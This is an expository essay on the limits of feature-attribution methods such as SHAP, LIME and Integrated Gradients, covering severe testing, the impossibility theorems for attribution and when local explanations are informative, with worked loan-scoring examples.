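Researchers often mistake explanations of a model for findings about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, or LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple linear formula. Of these papers, 42% used the results to draw conclusions about the data rather than the model, for example about what drives hotel guests' satisfaction.

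### Severe tests

Watson also objects that most explanation methods come with no error rates. He borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that a claim has good evidence only if it has passed a *severe test*, one it would probably have failed if it were false. In their usual form, SHAP and LIME don't report how often they credit a feature that has no effect or how often they miss one that matters.

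A second run of a deterministic program is as severe a test as possible of a claim about how a degree affects the decision for one applicant. If the claim is false, the run will show it. General claims are harder to test. Suppose an auditor changes D for 20 randomly chosen applicants, sees no change in the decisions and concludes that degrees don't matter. If a degree changed the decision for 10% of applicants, the chance of missing this would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Testing 29 applicants would bring it below 5%.

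Even a large sample can miss an effect if it comes from the wrong group. Under the "at least one" rule, an auditor could change the degree entry of a thousand applicants with stable jobs and never see a decision change. This wouldn't show that degrees have no effect on decisions about other applicants, because the sample left out everyone whose decision depends on a degree.

Watson and colleagues' method for sufficiency meets part of this demand. It starts with the simplest conditions and keeps those that pass a statistical test for sufficiency above a chosen level, such as 90%. It skips any more complicated condition that an accepted one already covers. The analyst sets the false positive rate in advance, and Watson and colleagues prove that no other method with the same rate finds more of the correct conditions. They favoured completeness over speed, so the search is practical only for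 a moderate number of features.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) applies similar standards to methods that give each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Its main theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function. The most common version of SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case in question. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations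 between features, but they have not proved it.

The theorem is about how the output changes when a feature moves within some range around its current value. An applicant might ask whether more years in her job would raise or lower her score, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a program scores applicants only by their years in the job, and half of all applicants have 5 years and half have 20. An applicant with 5 years scores 0.50 under each of these programs:

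| Program | Score at 4 years | At 5 | At 6 | At 20 | Average score | Share for her 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

With only one feature, completeness means that its share must equal her score minus the average score. The first two programs give her the same share, but another year would help her under the first and hurt her under the second. The first and third programs treat her the same between 4 and 6 years, but give her shares with opposite signs because the share also depends on how the program scores people with 20 years.

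Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible models is rich enough, there are such pairs for any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant's value. Take any test that uses only the feature's share to decide between the two. Let its *specificity* be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and its *sensitivity* the lowest among models with the second. Then

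specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, and linear models are not. The feature must also be able to take more than a few values, so the theorem does not cover a yes-or-no entry such as D.

This result describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether it mattered. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the case, or fit a linear formula there, sometimes did much better on tabular data. Every method was close to guessing on images, but this is less striking because each feature was a single pixel, and one pixel rarely matters much.

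The theorem limits what an analyst can infer from the shares, but not what she can learn by running the model, so it doesn't apply when she estimates a stated effect directly. Running the model once at 6 years would distinguish the first two programs in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model enough times to answer it.

The number of runs needed depends on how quickly the output can change. Suppose the score can change by at most 0.02 per year, and our applicant, who has 5 years, wants to know whether any number of years from 5 to 15 would change her score by 0.05 or more. If the scores at 9 and 13 years are the same as her current one, the answer is no, because every value in the range is within two years of 5, 9 or 13 and so can change the score by at most 0.04. Checking many features together takes far more runs. For a watermark of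 ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number needed to detect a small effect over 90% of the time without false alarms at roughly 20,000, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

An outsider may not know any limit on the model's complexity. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) proves that some such limit is necessary to draw conclusions about other cases from an explanation. The paper calls an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases. Finding any finite number of cases that get a different decision is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth or any continuous function, because such a model can change its answer immediately next to each case. Finding even one is informative if the tree has a known maximum depth, or if the score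 is available and has a known maximum rate of change.

Suppose a degree adds 0.10 to the score of an applicant with 5 years in her job. The effect for an otherwise identical applicant with 6 years could be anything unless there is a limit on how much the score can change per year. If the score can change by at most 0.02 per year, with or without a degree, the effect at 6 years must be between 0.06 and 0.14.

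These results concern conclusions that are certain, and Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work. A probable conclusion is enough for an average effect, and a large enough random sample of applicants can support one no matter how erratic the program is.
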